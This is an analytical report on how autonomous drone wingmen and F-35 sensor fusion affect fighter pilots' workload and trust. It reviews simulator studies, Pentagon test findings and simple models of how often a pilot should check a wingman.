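| Method | Median time to give an order | Median workload (NASA-TLX) |
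|---|---|---|
| Touch | 8.9 s | 50.8 |
| Voice | 9.1 s | 53.8 |
| Gaze and buttons | 10.4 s | 56.3 |
| Free choice | not reported separately | 49.6 |

The workload is moderate, though higher than the average of 43 that the F/A-18 pilots reported. The two studies used different tasks, and Dudek designed this one to keep pilots busy by making vehicles appear at an increasing rate. But the pilots' own jet circled automatically, so they reached this workload without having to fly or defend it.

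The time needed to give an order also matters. In Dudek's study, it was about nine seconds, and the fastest tenth of orders took between four and six seconds, depending on the method. In another study, six pilots who rated the whole system considered it very important to give orders immediately, without reviewing the plan first. Four of them asked for an "abort" command to get a drone out of danger. These findings support Heilemann and colleagues' concern about time-critical situations.

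Some missions in the ordering study included an extra task. In one version, pilots listened to radio traffic and had to say "check" when they heard their call sign. When they gave orders by voice, they missed more of these calls than when they used touch or gaze, since both tasks required them to speak, and they answered slightly more slowly. In the other version, they watched for a red triangle on the map and pressed a button when they saw it, and voice worked better than touch or gaze.

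This result matters for the radio peaks in the ATACM model because voice control competes with the radio. A flight lead has the same problem when talking to human wingmen. A second control method would let pilots switch away from voice during heavy radio traffic. Pilots in the study did switch from gaze to voice when symbols crowded the map, but they preferred voice overall, even in missions with the radio task, so they may not switch when it would help them.

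### Planning help that adapts to the pilot

Software could reduce the peaks in workload by giving more help when the pilot needs it. In the full missions at Munich, the planning software could intervene without being asked, depending on the situation. Participants thought it intervened neither too often nor too rarely. Heilemann and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment from their group in which adapting the help to the situation worked across several kinds of threat.

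This help responded to events in the mission, such as a threat. In 2021, the group planned as its next step to have the software also take estimates of the pilot's mental state and workload into account before it intervened, to avoid errors that automation can cause. These results therefore support help that adapts to the situation, but they do not show whether adapting to measured workload works better.

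It would be difficult for software to adapt to a pilot's workload, because it would need to measure that workload reliably within seconds and help without creating more work. A pilot working at full capacity may not have time to read a suggestion, and if the software changes the plan without asking, the pilot may lose track of what the drones are doing.

Workload also depended on how the software helped. Dudek had the same eight pilots choose attack directions and fuses for targets surrounded by other objects, some of them neutral. New targets appeared every 20 seconds. One version of the software proposed settings in advance, while the other let pilots choose and warned them if it found better ones. Pilots took a median of 6.3 seconds per order with proposals and 10.6 seconds with warnings. With proposals, they also reported a lower workload and attacked 94 per cent of the targets, compared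 with 89 per cent with warnings.

Both versions sometimes gave deliberately wrong advice. Pilots said that errors were more obvious when the software objected to their choice, but they made about as many mistakes with either version. The version that objected was meant to make pilots think first, but in eight cases they deliberately submitted bad settings so that it would object and show them its own answer, which was slower than getting a proposal directly.

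A simpler kind of adaptation would be to delay minor messages until the pilot has time for them, though someone would have to decide which messages can wait. Most of the pilots who rated the whole system wanted more control over when they dealt with questions from the drones, and some felt these questions disrupted the mission. Delaying minor messages would address the cause of the peaks in the ATACM model, where the calls were short but came at bad moments.

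### Why the two cases seem to disagree

In the American model, Andrews and colleagues compared a pilot who has drones with one who has none. In the Munich experiments, Heilemann and colleagues compared planning software with manual planning, and then asked whether pilots could cope with complete missions. Their participants never flew the same missions without drones, so the drones may have increased their workload by a quarter, as in the model, while leaving it manageable.

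The Munich cockpit also automated some of the pilot's other work. We can roughly estimate the effect from the ATACM scores. Steering the jet towards a target scores about 11. If an autopilot removed that task completely, the peak of 61 would fall to about 50, which no longer counts as saturated. If the task had been running throughout the engagement, the average would fall from 42 to about 31, slightly below the lone pilot's 34. The real saving would be smaller because the pilot would still have to watch the autopilot, but it could still offset much of the work of commanding three drones.

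If this explains the difference, the automation in the crewed jet was largely responsible for it. A lone pilot with the same autopilot and automated radar would have had less to do than either. The Munich results would then be good evidence for automating the cockpit before adding wingmen, but weaker evidence that wingmen themselves reduce workload.

The missions also differed. Every ATACM engagement was a ten-minute fight against four aircraft, and the model did not include the flight there. The Munich missions ran from take-off to landing, with time to plan on the way, so a few hard minutes would have made up a smaller part of what the participants remembered afterwards.

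The two cases largely agree on average workload. The model's average of 42 is well below saturation, and the Munich participants called their workload manageable. Both groups of researchers also expected trouble when events come quickly. Andrews and colleagues found that workload peaked during attacks, and Heilemann and colleagues worried that delegation would be too slow in critical situations.

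The ATACM scores and the pilots' own reports are still hard to reconcile on how bad those moments are. The scores are calculated as if the pilot does every task as it comes up, whereas real pilots put things off. Two radio calls during an attack would count as overload in the model, but a pilot who let both wait might miss something important and could still honestly say afterwards that the mission had never been too much.

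## What happens to the pilot's workload when a wingman makes mistakes?

The pilots in the Munich missions spent little time monitoring their drones, but those drones never failed. When a wingman makes a mistake, the pilot has to deal with it and then decide how closely to watch the wingman afterward. The first task ends once the wingman is useful again or the pilot gives up on it, but any extra monitoring can last for the rest of the mission.

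Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot normally glances at each of four wingmen for two seconds once a minute. One of them drops out of formation, and the pilot spends 40 seconds dealing with it. For the next ten minutes the pilot checks that wingman every 15 seconds, which takes 80 seconds instead of 20. The extra watching takes a minute, longer than dealing with the mistake itself. If the pilot becomes suspicious of the other three and watches them just as closely, the extra watching takes four of the ten minutes.

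### Noticing a mistake and finding its cause

A pilot can see on the display when a wingman falls behind, but may find out that it has mistaken a decoy for a missile site only when another sensor gives a conflicting reading or a missile has been wasted. The research on complacency also found that busy people are poor at catching errors in automation that usually works.

The kind of error affects which of the pilot's jobs suffers. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had four groups of people fly a simulated drone while searching the ground, and tracked where they looked. One group monitored the drone's systems without help, and another had an aid that was always right. The other two had aids that were right 60 per cent of the time, one prone to false alarms and the other to missing faults.

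The results fitted a model in which misses and false alarms cause different problems. When an aid misses faults, people watch the raw readings themselves, which takes attention away from their other tasks. When it raises false alarms, they respond to its warnings more slowly or not at all.

If a wingman overlooked enemy aircraft, the pilot would have to go back to searching the sky, the job the wingman was supposed to take over. If it reported aircraft that weren't there, the pilot would have to check each report, until the pilot began to ignore the reports, including the true ones. Engineers can trade one kind of error for the other by changing the confidence level required for a report, but the pilot has extra work either way.

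Finding the cause of a mistake can take longer than noticing it. A wingman that lags may have engine trouble, a wrong speed setting or battle damage, or it may be avoiding a threat that the pilot hasn't seen. Ordering it to catch up would be right in some of these cases and would lose the aircraft in others. Software that points out the problem could save time, as it seemed to do in Munich with pilots' own planning mistakes. But that software had the plan's constraints to check against, whereas a wingman with a faulty sensor may not detect the fault.

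### Does one drone's mistake lower trust in the others?

In earlier laboratory work, Keller and Rice found that errors by one unreliable part of a system also lowered people's trust in the reliable parts. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, call this contagion, and other researchers call it the pull-down effect. If fighter pilots react this way, a single mistake in the example would add four minutes of watching instead of one.

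Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Mator and colleagues tested how a drone's mistakes affect the workload of 13 experienced fighter pilots (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*). In an immersive cockpit simulator, the pilots supervised four drones on the way to a ground target. In two of the six scenarios, every drone flew properly. In the other four, one drone lagged behind the formation for a while and then corrected itself.

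In Mator and Piper's study, pilots had 20 seconds to report a drone's error before an air battle manager told them about it over the headset. At the end of each scenario, they chose one drone to strike an important target, so the researchers could see which one they trusted. The pilots also used seven-point scales to rate their trust in the drones and how mentally demanding it was to work with them.

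The unreliable drone created significantly more workload for the pilots than the reliable ones did. But the pilots did not trust the other drones significantly less. They seem to have judged each drone by its own behaviour, which would limit the extra monitoring to the unreliable one.

Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out a modest pull-down effect, and Lyons warned against relying on one small study. The study also made it easy to tell which drone was at fault. The pilots knew they had to look for errors, and the battle manager told anyone who missed the error which drone had made it. The error was mild and corrected itself. In combat, a pilot might know only that two wingmen disagree about what is ahead, and would have to doubt both until one turned out to be wrong.

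Pilots who trusted the drones more also reported less workload. Trust may have reduced workload because trusting pilots check the drones less. Alternatively, the lagging drone may have annoyed pilots, lowering their trust, while also giving them more to do. An air force could reduce workload by raising trust only if the first explanation is right.

It can also be reasonable to lose trust in the other drones after one fails. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, the other of the Air Force's two new designs, crashed shortly after take-off. Ryan, in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*, reports that its maker, General Atomics, traced the crash to the way the autopilot calculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was a new design for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The company treated the fault as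 a problem with the type and changed the software before resuming flights. A pilot leading several of these aircraft would have had good reason to distrust all of them.

Say there is a 30 per cent chance that a mistake comes from software that all four wingmen share. If it does, each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of making the same mistake later in the mission. If it doesn't, the chance is 2 per cent. For each of the other wingmen, the chance is then

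$$0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.02 \approx 0.16.$$

A pilot who still assumed a 2 per cent failure rate would trust the other wingmen far too much. That rate would be about right if the pilot could see that a missile fragment had damaged the first wingman. To trust a group of wingmen the right amount, the pilot therefore needs to know why one of them failed, and may not have time to find out.

Lyons's team also varied whether the four drones were of one type or two, but this made no significant difference to the pilots' judgements. This surprised Lyons, who thought the scenario may not have given the pilots enough reason to care about the types. The type would matter with real aircraft, because a software fault in one design might not affect another.

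### When the wingmen's target data are wrong

A mistaken report about a target gives the pilot fewer cues that something is wrong than a gap in the formation does. Scielzo and Lin (2025) studied such reports in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*. CAE, a simulator and training company, ran and paid for the experiment. The participants were 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with little or no flying experience. They all flew an F-16 simulator and used a tablet in the cockpit to direct four drones against enemy air defences.

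Each mission lasted up to 15 minutes and contained five radar signals, each from a real target or a decoy. The tablet combined the drones' sensor readings into a confidence score for each signal, and a score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack. The experimenters made some of the scores misleading. Participants could check a score by opening each drone's readings, and after every decision they learned whether the signal was real.

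All five scores were right in one mission and wrong in another. A third mission began with three good scores and ended with two bad ones, and a fourth began with three bad scores and ended with two good ones. (The paper's table of the design gives different sequences for two of the missions, but the results fit the description in its text.)

Participants rated their trust at an average of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the two missions with mostly good scores, and at 2.4 in the other two. When the scores were mostly good, they also followed the recommendations more often and told targets from decoys more accurately. Differences between the missions accounted for more than half of the variation in both compliance and accuracy.

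Participants' trust moved in the right direction, and they followed bad recommendations less often, but the bad data still led them to make more mistakes. Either they did not open the individual readings often enough, or they couldn't work out the right answer from them while also flying the jet. They also had the advantage of a report that corrected them after every decision. A pilot who fires at a decoy in combat may not find out until much later.

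Scielzo and Lin concluded that trust formed early in a mission and did not change much when the quality of the scores did. Their experiment alone can't establish this, because the mission that began well also had more good scores overall. An earlier CAE study, *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), avoided this problem by giving every mission an equal, alternating mix of good and poor suggestions and varying only the order. Its 28 participants supervised four or eight drones searching for tornado survivors, while software suggested flight paths. When a mission opened with poor suggestions, people rejected good ones about 30 per cent more often.

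A wingman that makes a mistake in the first minutes could therefore create extra work for the rest of the flight, even if it makes no more mistakes. In the later CAE study, people's trust seemed to reset when a new mission began.

There is much less evidence about workload. In two of the four missions, the researchers tried to add work by having some fishing boats turn hostile, so that participants had to steer around them. NASA-TLX workload ratings were related to performance in only one mission, which combined hostile boats with three bad scores at the start. In that mission, participants who reported more workload followed fewer recommendations (a correlation of −.51) and were less accurate (−.45). Scielzo and Lin thought the boats may not have been demanding enough.

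Even in that mission, high workload may not have caused the mistakes. Half of the participants had never flown a fighter, and inexperience could make the task feel harder and lead to more errors. The researchers did not report whether workload was higher when the scores were wrong, so the experiment does not directly show how much bad target data added to the pilot's workload.

CAE was involved in the paper and has an interest in two of its recommendations. The paper recommends that other researchers use a trust scale that CAE staff helped to develop, and it calls for more training with autonomous wingmen. These interests don't obviously bias the finding that people trust accurate data more, which is unsurprising.

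### Practice at checking targets

Pilots may need to check a wingman's targets however much they trust it, because many air forces want a human to decide whether to use lethal force. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) at the French air force academy's research centre tested whether practice makes this checking easier. Forty military aircrew, averaging about 24 years old, flew a fighter in virtual reality for 15 minutes, following the terrain at low level.

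Every 90 seconds, an image appeared in the cockpit with a target, a reference point and a statement about where the target lay relative to that point. The pilot had up to ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct, and half of the statements were false. After this first flight, 18 of the aircrew spent 45 minutes at an ordinary computer judging 160 more statements, with feedback on each answer. The other 22 did no training. Everyone flew again 24 hours later.

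| | Trained group, first and second flight | Untrained group, first and second flight |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgements | 48%, then 25% | 51%, then 43% |
| Time to respond | 7.5 s, then 6.0 s | 7.9 s, then 7.1 s |
| Workload (four NASA-TLX scales) | 14.0, then 12.5 | 14.4, then 13.2 |

Training nearly halved the errors and made the aircrew faster. But perceived workload fell by about the same amount in the trained and untrained groups, probably because everyone had got used to the simulator. Hurault and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflected the whole mission rather than the checking task. The timings support this, since ten checks of 7.5 seconds take only 75 seconds of a 15-minute flight, and the trained group saved about 16 seconds of this, against 8 in the untrained group. Such a small saving would barely register in a rating of the whole flight.

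The error rates on the first flight are more worrying than the workload scores. People who guessed would be wrong about half the time, and aircrew who were busy flying low did hardly better. A check that unreliable provides little of the benefit of human control, even though a human appears to be in control.

Whether a check improves decisions also depends on how reliable the wingman is. If a wingman proposes 100 targets and 90 are correct, a trained pilot who misjudges a quarter of both the good and the bad proposals would reject about 22 good targets and approve two or three bad ones. The pilot would make 25 mistakes, compared with 10 for someone who approved everything. The check would prevent seven or eight attacks on the wrong target but lead to about 22 missed opportunities, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong attack is at least three times as bad as a missed one. With the 48 per cent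 error rate from before training, a wrong attack would have to be more than eight times as bad.

Most people would probably accept either ratio when the wrong target might be a civilian vehicle, but the case for checking is weaker when the wingman is choosing which radar to jam. The training study doesn't show how good pilots would be in practice. It tested only one spatial judgement, and real wingmen should be right much more than half the time, which gives pilots less practice at spotting errors. The untrained group did no alternative exercise, so the study can't show whether the benefit came from the feedback or from more time on the task.

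### Checking too much and checking too little

Trusting a wingman too little adds to the pilot's workload, and trusting it too much leads to a poor response when it fails, as Mator and Piper point out. A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. If a pilot checks a wingman every $T$ seconds and each check takes $k$ seconds, checking takes up a share $k/T$ of the pilot's time. A failure that happens at a random moment goes unnoticed for $T/2$ seconds on average. If failures occur at a rate of $\lambda$ per second, and each second of unnoticed failure costs as much as $h$ seconds of the pilot's attention, the total cost and the interval that minimises it are

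$$\frac{k}{T} + \lambda h \frac{T}{2}, \qquad T^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{\lambda h}}.$$

With two-second checks, one failure an hour and $h = 4$, the best interval between checks is 60 seconds. The pilot then spends about 3 per cent of the time checking each wingman. A failed wingman flies for 30 seconds on average before the pilot notices, covering 7.5 kilometres at 250 metres a second.

Because of the square root, if the wingman became four times as likely to fail, the best interval between checks would only halve, from 60 seconds to 30. The pilot in the earlier example, who went from 60 seconds to 15 after one mistake, was acting as if the wingman had become 16 times as likely to fail. That may be right if the mistake revealed a serious fault, but it is probably excessive after a brief lag in formation.

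Pilots may overreact to a wingman's failure. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, a paper on pill-recognition software, summarises earlier findings that people lose trust after failures more easily than they build it through successes. Trust becomes more stable as they gain experience with a system. Air forces could use simulators to take pilots through this unstable period before a war, provided the simulated wingmen fail about as often as the real ones and in the same ways. A cockpit aid might also help pilots divide their attention among wingmen, though Smith and Schnell tested theirs only with software that was supposedly flying the pilot's own jet.

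In the model, a glance is enough to reveal the failure. This is true when a wingman is in the wrong place, but not when it has misidentified a target. To catch that kind of error, the pilot has to examine each report, so the work grows with the number of reports. In the tornado study by Hartzler and colleagues, participants read 81 per cent of the 841 sets of suggestions before deciding. Of the sets they did not read first, they rejected four times as many as they accepted.

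The software didn't update a suggested path as the drone moved, so a person who spent time checking the path before accepting it sent the drone back to where it had been when the suggestion appeared. Better software could prevent this backtracking, but a fast jet's plan will still go out of date while the pilot studies it.

Hartzler and colleagues thought people checked the software so often because they had time to. In a harder task, people would have to abandon other work to check it, and under continuous overload they might accept its suggestions without trusting them. Similarly, a fighter pilot under missile attack may remember that a wingman misidentified a target ten minutes ago and still approve its next one because there is no time to check it.

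## What does experience with F-22 and F-35 sensor fusion show?

The F-22 and F-35 use sensor fusion, in which software combines the readings of several sensors into one track for each object, a job pilots used to do themselves. If fusion has reduced these pilots' workload, that is some reason to expect other automation, including autonomous wingmen, to do the same. The F-35 is better documented than the F-22. Its radar descends from the F-22's, and its designers copied the F-22's practice of releasing software in blocks, but findings about one jet's fusion may not apply to the other's.

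### From several sensors to one symbol

In older jets, pilots did most of the sensor fusion themselves. Hurst, the former F-15C pilot whom Roza interviewed, had one colour display, a moving map six inches square. His other displays were monochrome green, and the cockpit also had dials and about 200 switches, buttons and knobs. According to *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018), which gives the view of Lockheed Martin's engineers, a pilot intercepting another aircraft spent minutes setting up radar scans and adjusting the radar's tilt, gain and refresh rate while watching several displays. The pilot also had to judge whether a radar contact and a warning from another sensor came from the same aircraft, and remember the result while moving on to the next one.

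In the F-35, software does this. Suppose an enemy fighter approaches:

1. Infrared cameras around the jet detect its heat. They give its direction, but not its distance or which side it belongs to.
2. The software compares the detection with the tracks it already has. If none matches, it starts a new one.
3. It estimates the aircraft's position, speed and type, and how uncertain each estimate is.
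4. About once a second, it ranks all the tracks and checks what information each one lacks. This one lacks a distance, so the software orders the radar to look in that direction.
5. The radar measures the distance. The electronic warfare system, which listens for other aircraft's radars, may recognise the type, and another F-35 may send its own measurements. The software adds all of this to the same track.
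6. The pilot sees one symbol.

If a tracked fighter leaves the radar's field of view, the infrared cameras can keep tracking it until another sensor picks it up. Skaff, a Lockheed engineer quoted in SLDinfo's *The F-35 and Advanced Sensor Fusion*, says this cooperation keeps the pilot's workload manageable. The sensors do this without needing the pilot's approval, but the pilot can ask the system to concentrate on a particular target.

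Aviation Today (2018) reported an example from Thomas Frey, Lockheed's chief scientist for information fusion. If 35 aircraft were near an F-35, its infrared sensors might detect all 35, its electronic warfare system 22 and its radar six. A pilot with three separate displays would have to sort 63 detections into 35 aircraft. Fusion shows the 35 aircraft and gives the software's confidence in each identification as a percentage.

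### Why one aircraft can become two

Matching detections is difficult because every measurement has some error. Lemons and colleagues don't give the F-35's matching rule, but a common textbook test compares the distance $d$ between two reported positions with their typical errors, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The software treats them as one aircraft if

$$\frac{d^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2} < 9,$$

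where 9 is a typical choice of threshold. Suppose two jets report positions 1,200 metres apart, each with an error of 300 metres. The ratio is 8, so the software shows one symbol. If it wrongly assumed errors of 200 metres, the ratio would be 18, and one enemy aircraft would appear as two. But the same test, with the correct errors, would merge two real fighters flying 500 metres apart. Moving the threshold makes one mistake rarer and the other more common, and only better measurements reduce both.

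Both mistakes add to the pilot's workload. A pilot who sees two symbols close together has to decide whether they represent two aircraft or one, which affects how many missiles to fire. When two fighters appear as one symbol, the pilot has no extra work until the second fighter appears, probably at a bad moment.

F-35s exchange detailed measurements over a datalink, and Lemons and colleagues acknowledge that engineers found it hard to ensure that every track on the display was real and appeared only once. The engineers devoted the last few software builds of the jet's main development phase to reducing display clutter.

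Sharing data can also make the software overstate its precision. Suppose jet A measures a position with an error of 300 metres and sends it to jet B, which combines it with its own data and sends back the result. If A treats that result as a new measurement, it counts its own reading twice. Two independent measurements with errors of 300 metres would combine to give an error of about 212 metres, so the software could report that smaller error without any new information. To prevent this, each F-35 sends out only what its own sensors observed. It uses information from other aircraft, which Frey called "rumors", in its own picture but does not pass it on.

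The confidence figures are meant to show the pilot which tracks need checking. If they were too high, the pilot would check too little, much as people in the CAE experiment acted on misleading target scores.

### Work that moved to the ground

Some of the work that fusion takes from the pilot goes to other people. To recognise an enemy radar, the F-35 needs a file describing the signals it is likely to encounter in a region. A US government laboratory in Florida builds these files for American jets before the mission. The pilot can also set how well the sensors must identify an aircraft before the software treats it as meeting the rules of engagement. Both arrangements let people make decisions before the fight, when they have more time to think.

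They also make the pilot depend on how well others did their work. The Pentagon's operational test office, known as DOT&E, reported in the fiscal 2015 edition of *F-35 JSF*, its annual chapter on the jet, that the programme had made the laboratory cut short its planned testing. The laboratory had to deliver a limited file before the Marine Corps declared its first F-35s ready for combat in July 2015. In the fiscal 2016 edition, DOT&E did not expect fully validated files for the next major software version to be ready before June 2018. If a radar is missing from the file, the pilot may have to identify it from other clues, perhaps during a fight.

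### What pilots report

Testimony from pilots who moved from older jets is valuable because they can compare those jets with the newer ones. According to DevX, Lockheed test pilot Tony Wilson said that fusion reduces workload and makes pilots "true tacticians" who are no longer mainly sensor managers. His colleague Chris Spinelli, who served 24 years in the Air Force, said the F-35 gave him better situation awareness than anything else he had flown. Lockheed Martin's *Outsight In* (2024) quotes serving Air Force officers, including an F-35 pilot who said, "The F-35 knows what you want".

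Lockheed employs two of these witnesses and chose the quotations from the others. Their claims are still plausible where they describe particular tasks, since pilots can hardly be mistaken about whether they still adjust the radar's tilt and gain by hand. Total workload is harder to judge from memory, especially when the new jet also brought new displays, tactics and missions. Better situation awareness doesn't show that workload fell, because pilots can know more about the fight and work just as hard.

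Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* reported that pilots find the F-35 easier to fly than traditional fighters, which leaves them more attention for its data. Some of the relief they credit to fusion may therefore come from the flight controls.

### What the Pentagon's testers found

The test office's reports are less favorable to the manufacturer and more detailed. In its fiscal 2015 report, DOT&E found faults in fusion, electronic warfare and weapons in the software the Marine Corps was using when it declared its jets ready. These faults gave pilots ambiguous threat displays and limited their ability to respond. In combat, the jets would have needed outside controllers to help them avoid threats, find targets and manage their weapons.

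This support can relieve the pilot of some work, but it comes over the radio or a datalink. In the model of three drones against four enemy aircraft, a call at a busy moment could push a pilot to the limit. An ambiguous display may therefore mean that pilots again have to build a picture of the situation themselves, while also talking to the people helping them.

In 11 of 12 weapons test events, the test controllers had to step in to overcome the system's faults so that the jet could find, identify and engage the target. The programme also made some events easier, for example by changing the spacing between targets or limiting how they could manoeuvre. It then tried to correct the fusion faults and flew the new software on 17 test flights. The new software performed somewhat better but still had trouble telling ground targets from clutter, so the programme fielded the earlier version and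 postponed the corrections.

The radar was also unstable. Testers recorded each time the pilot had to reset it or a fault affected its performance before correcting itself. This happened once every 32.5 flight hours on average with the last version of the 2015 combat software, and once every 4.3 hours with a later version adapted for new processors.

To see what this means for a mission, assume that the faults occur at random. With $n$ jets flying for $t$ hours and an average of $m$ hours between faults, the chance of at least one fault is

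$$P = 1 - e^{-nt/m}.$$

For four jets on a two-hour flight, that is 22 per cent with the first version and 84 per cent with the second. Many of these faults would have needed no action, so the figures are an upper limit on how often a pilot had to reset a radar. The programme later restored stability to about its earlier level, and by October 2016 the Air Force considered five of its seven most serious complaints fixed. But DOT&E reported that the services had listed 276 combat performance faults as critical to correct in the next major version, and that the software delivered for testing that December addressed fewer than half.

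Pilots also sometimes had to make up for missing functions. The National Interest's *F-35*, a critical article that draws on the test office's findings, reported that pilots had to calculate by hand how long a weapon would take to reach its target, which matters when ground troops need an attack to land at an exact time. The example is specialised, but it shows how a jet that automates one task can add work elsewhere if its software lacks a function the job needs.

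The designers of the F-35's helmet, which projects flight information and camera images onto the visor, also intended it to reduce workload. In early versions, the picture jittered and lagged behind the pilot's head movements. The testers found the newer helmet better, but pilots still had to learn not to turn their heads too fast. In fiscal 2015, DOT&E wanted more realistic tests of whether the helmet reduced workload, especially when pilots were using weapons. POGO, a watchdog group critical of the programme, wrote that some fixes to the earlier helmet had increased the pilot's workload.

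We should be careful about how much to infer from these reports, because the test office's job is to find faults and it spends little time on what works. A list of faults also doesn't show how often each one troubled a pilot on an ordinary flight. Even a pilot who had to sort out a few duplicate tracks may have done less sorting than an F-15C pilot, who had no fusion software.

### What later reports leave open

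The F-35's operational test team finished the jet's main operational tests in 2023, and DOT&E observed much of the testing. According to DOT&E's 2022 report, the tests covered several kinds of mission, and some compared the jet with older fighters against surface-to-air missile threats. Such tests might show how hard pilots were working, but the results went into a classified report in February 2024. DOT&E's public report for that year, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, leaves out the findings on effectiveness. POGO obtained the classified report through a freedom of information request, but it was heavily redacted.

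According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the latest public report, which covers fiscal 2025, pilots may still have to reset the jet's mission systems in flight when they become unstable, which could have severe consequences in combat. The maintenance system doesn't log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended not to report them all, so any estimate of the extra work based on official reliability figures would be too low. The report contains nothing about false tracks or workload.

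The testers also wrote 17 new fault reports that year on the latest software for most of the fleet. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. A pilot who had learned which functions to rely on would have to learn again after an update, which makes calibrated trust harder to maintain.

Identification is still improving as well. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that an AI model in the fusion system had put its own identification of a contact on the pilot's display during a test flight. Trimble, in *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID*, described it as a way to solve an identification problem in real time, which suggests that the existing software still has trouble identifying some contacts. A better identification would spare the pilot some work, but if it conflicted with the existing software's identification, the pilot would have to decide between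 them.

### Could something else explain the relief?

None of these test reports and interviews includes workload scores for the same pilots flying the same mission with and without fusion. The best public evidence for relief is therefore a clear account of which tasks the software took over, supported by the opinions of pilots who have flown both kinds of jet. Based on that evidence, fusion probably reduced the work of managing sensors, but its effect on total workload is uncertain.

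Comparing F-35 pilots with pilots of older jets can't isolate the effect of sensor fusion on workload, because too much else differs. The F-35 is hard to detect on radar, which may give its pilot more time to think even without fusion. Pilots also fly it with different tactics. Air forces choose the first pilots for a new jet carefully, and test pilots are unusually skilled, so both groups may cope with a workload that would trouble an average pilot. Every F-35 has a single seat, so we can't compare one pilot using fusion with two people sharing the sensors in the same aircraft.

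The software also changed over the years, so a pilot who flew with the 2015 version and one who flew in 2025 used different systems. Even two new jets may differ. To make its latest computers stable, the programme gave the jets that carry them a reduced version of the software, with some combat functions switched off. It had delivered 158 jets with these computers to the US services by the end of September 2025. A claim that F-35 pilots find the work easier could therefore be true of one version but not another.

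Winning is not a reliable sign of a light workload. Lemons and colleagues point to a large 2017 exercise in which the F-35 destroyed 20 aircraft in simulated combat for each one lost. Fusion probably helped, but stealth would produce a similar result, and the pilots might have been very busy.

A simulator experiment could give better evidence. Pilots could fly the same missions and perform the same tasks with full fusion, with separate sensor displays, and with fusion that sometimes shows duplicates, while researchers measure workload at the busiest moments. Suitable simulators may be available, as the Air Force planned to open a simulation centre in Nevada with up to 12 F-35 cockpits and four F-22 cockpits. Lockheed developed the F-35's cockpit through several years of simulation, so it may already have some of this data.

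### Did new duties fill the time that fusion freed?

Even if fusion reduced the work of each task, commanders may have asked pilots to do more. The safety researchers David Woods and Erik Hollnagel describe this as a general pattern, often called the law of stretched systems. When a technology makes a job easier, organisations use the spare capacity to do more or work faster, until people are about as busy as before.

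Suppose, to use invented numbers, that managing sensors takes 30 per cent of an F-16 pilot's attention and fusion cuts that to 10 per cent. If the air force then gives the pilot jamming and reconnaissance work that takes 15 per cent, the total falls by only five points. The pilot could truthfully say both that fusion saved a lot of work and that the job is nearly as demanding as before.

The F-35's missions fit this pattern. According to DOT&E's 2023 report, pilots in the operational tests attacked enemy aircraft, defended against aircraft and cruise missiles, suppressed air defences, scouted and carried out electronic attacks. The jet's radar can also serve as a jammer. Lockheed designed the F-35 to replace aging aircraft with different missions, and Lemons and colleagues write that this required a new approach to single-seat avionics. Fusion helped make it possible to give one person so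 many jobs.

During the F-35's development, AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, wrote that the pilot was "his or her own chief information officer". Defense One reported that military leaders often describe the jet as a flying command centre whose pilot works more like a team captain. If these descriptions are accurate, air forces replaced some of the work that sensor fusion saved pilots with command duties before any autonomous wingman arrived. More recently, F-22 pilots have taken on such duties by directing drones in tests.

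However, a long list of missions doesn't prove that pilots are busier. An F-35 pilot doesn't carry out every mission on one flight, and F-16 pilots also had several kinds of mission. Some of the new work is automatic, such as sending measurements to other F-35s without the pilot selecting them. The F-35 can also share tracks with older jets over another datalink. Frey's colleague Greg Lemons told Aviation Today that the difficulty with the older link was making sure other aircraft's software could interpret the data. Lockheed's engineers worked on that problem before pilots had to deal with it.

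Enemy weapons may also have made the job harder. Aerospace Testing International reported in December 2025 that "helmet fire", pilots' slang for being overwhelmed by incoming data, is still relevant in jets like the F-35. It also noted that anti-aircraft weapons now reach further, so pilots enter the danger area sooner and stay in it longer. That could make F-35 pilots busier even if their duties had not grown.

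To test Woods and Hollnagel's idea properly, an air force would need to count pilots' tasks per flight and measure their workload, both before and after fusion. Experience with the F-35 suggests that new duties offset some of the relief, but it doesn't show that they offset all of it. An F-35 pilot may be able to do work that would have overloaded an F-16 pilot.

### From information to action

Unlike an autonomous wingman, which acts on the world, fusion only gives the pilot information. In the 1980s, DARPA's Pilot's Associate programme tried something in between. It set out to build a group of expert systems that would assess the situation, plan, and advise the pilot. These aims are closer to those of today's planning aids for wingmen than to those of fusion, but they don't show that the programme reduced pilots' workload.

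The analogy with fusion works best when a wingman serves as another sensor. An infrared sensor on one jet gives only a direction to a target. A second sensor some distance away gives another direction, and the target lies where the lines cross. For a target at range $R$, with a distance $b$ between the two aircraft across the line of sight, an error $\Delta\theta$ in the angle between the lines causes a range error of roughly

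$$\Delta R \approx \frac{R^2}{b}\,\Delta\theta.$$

Two aircraft 5 kilometres apart, each with an angular error of one thousandth of a radian, would locate a target 60 kilometres away to within about 720 metres. If they were 20 kilometres apart, the error would fall to about 180 metres. A distant wingman could therefore help locate the target more precisely without adding a second symbol for it.

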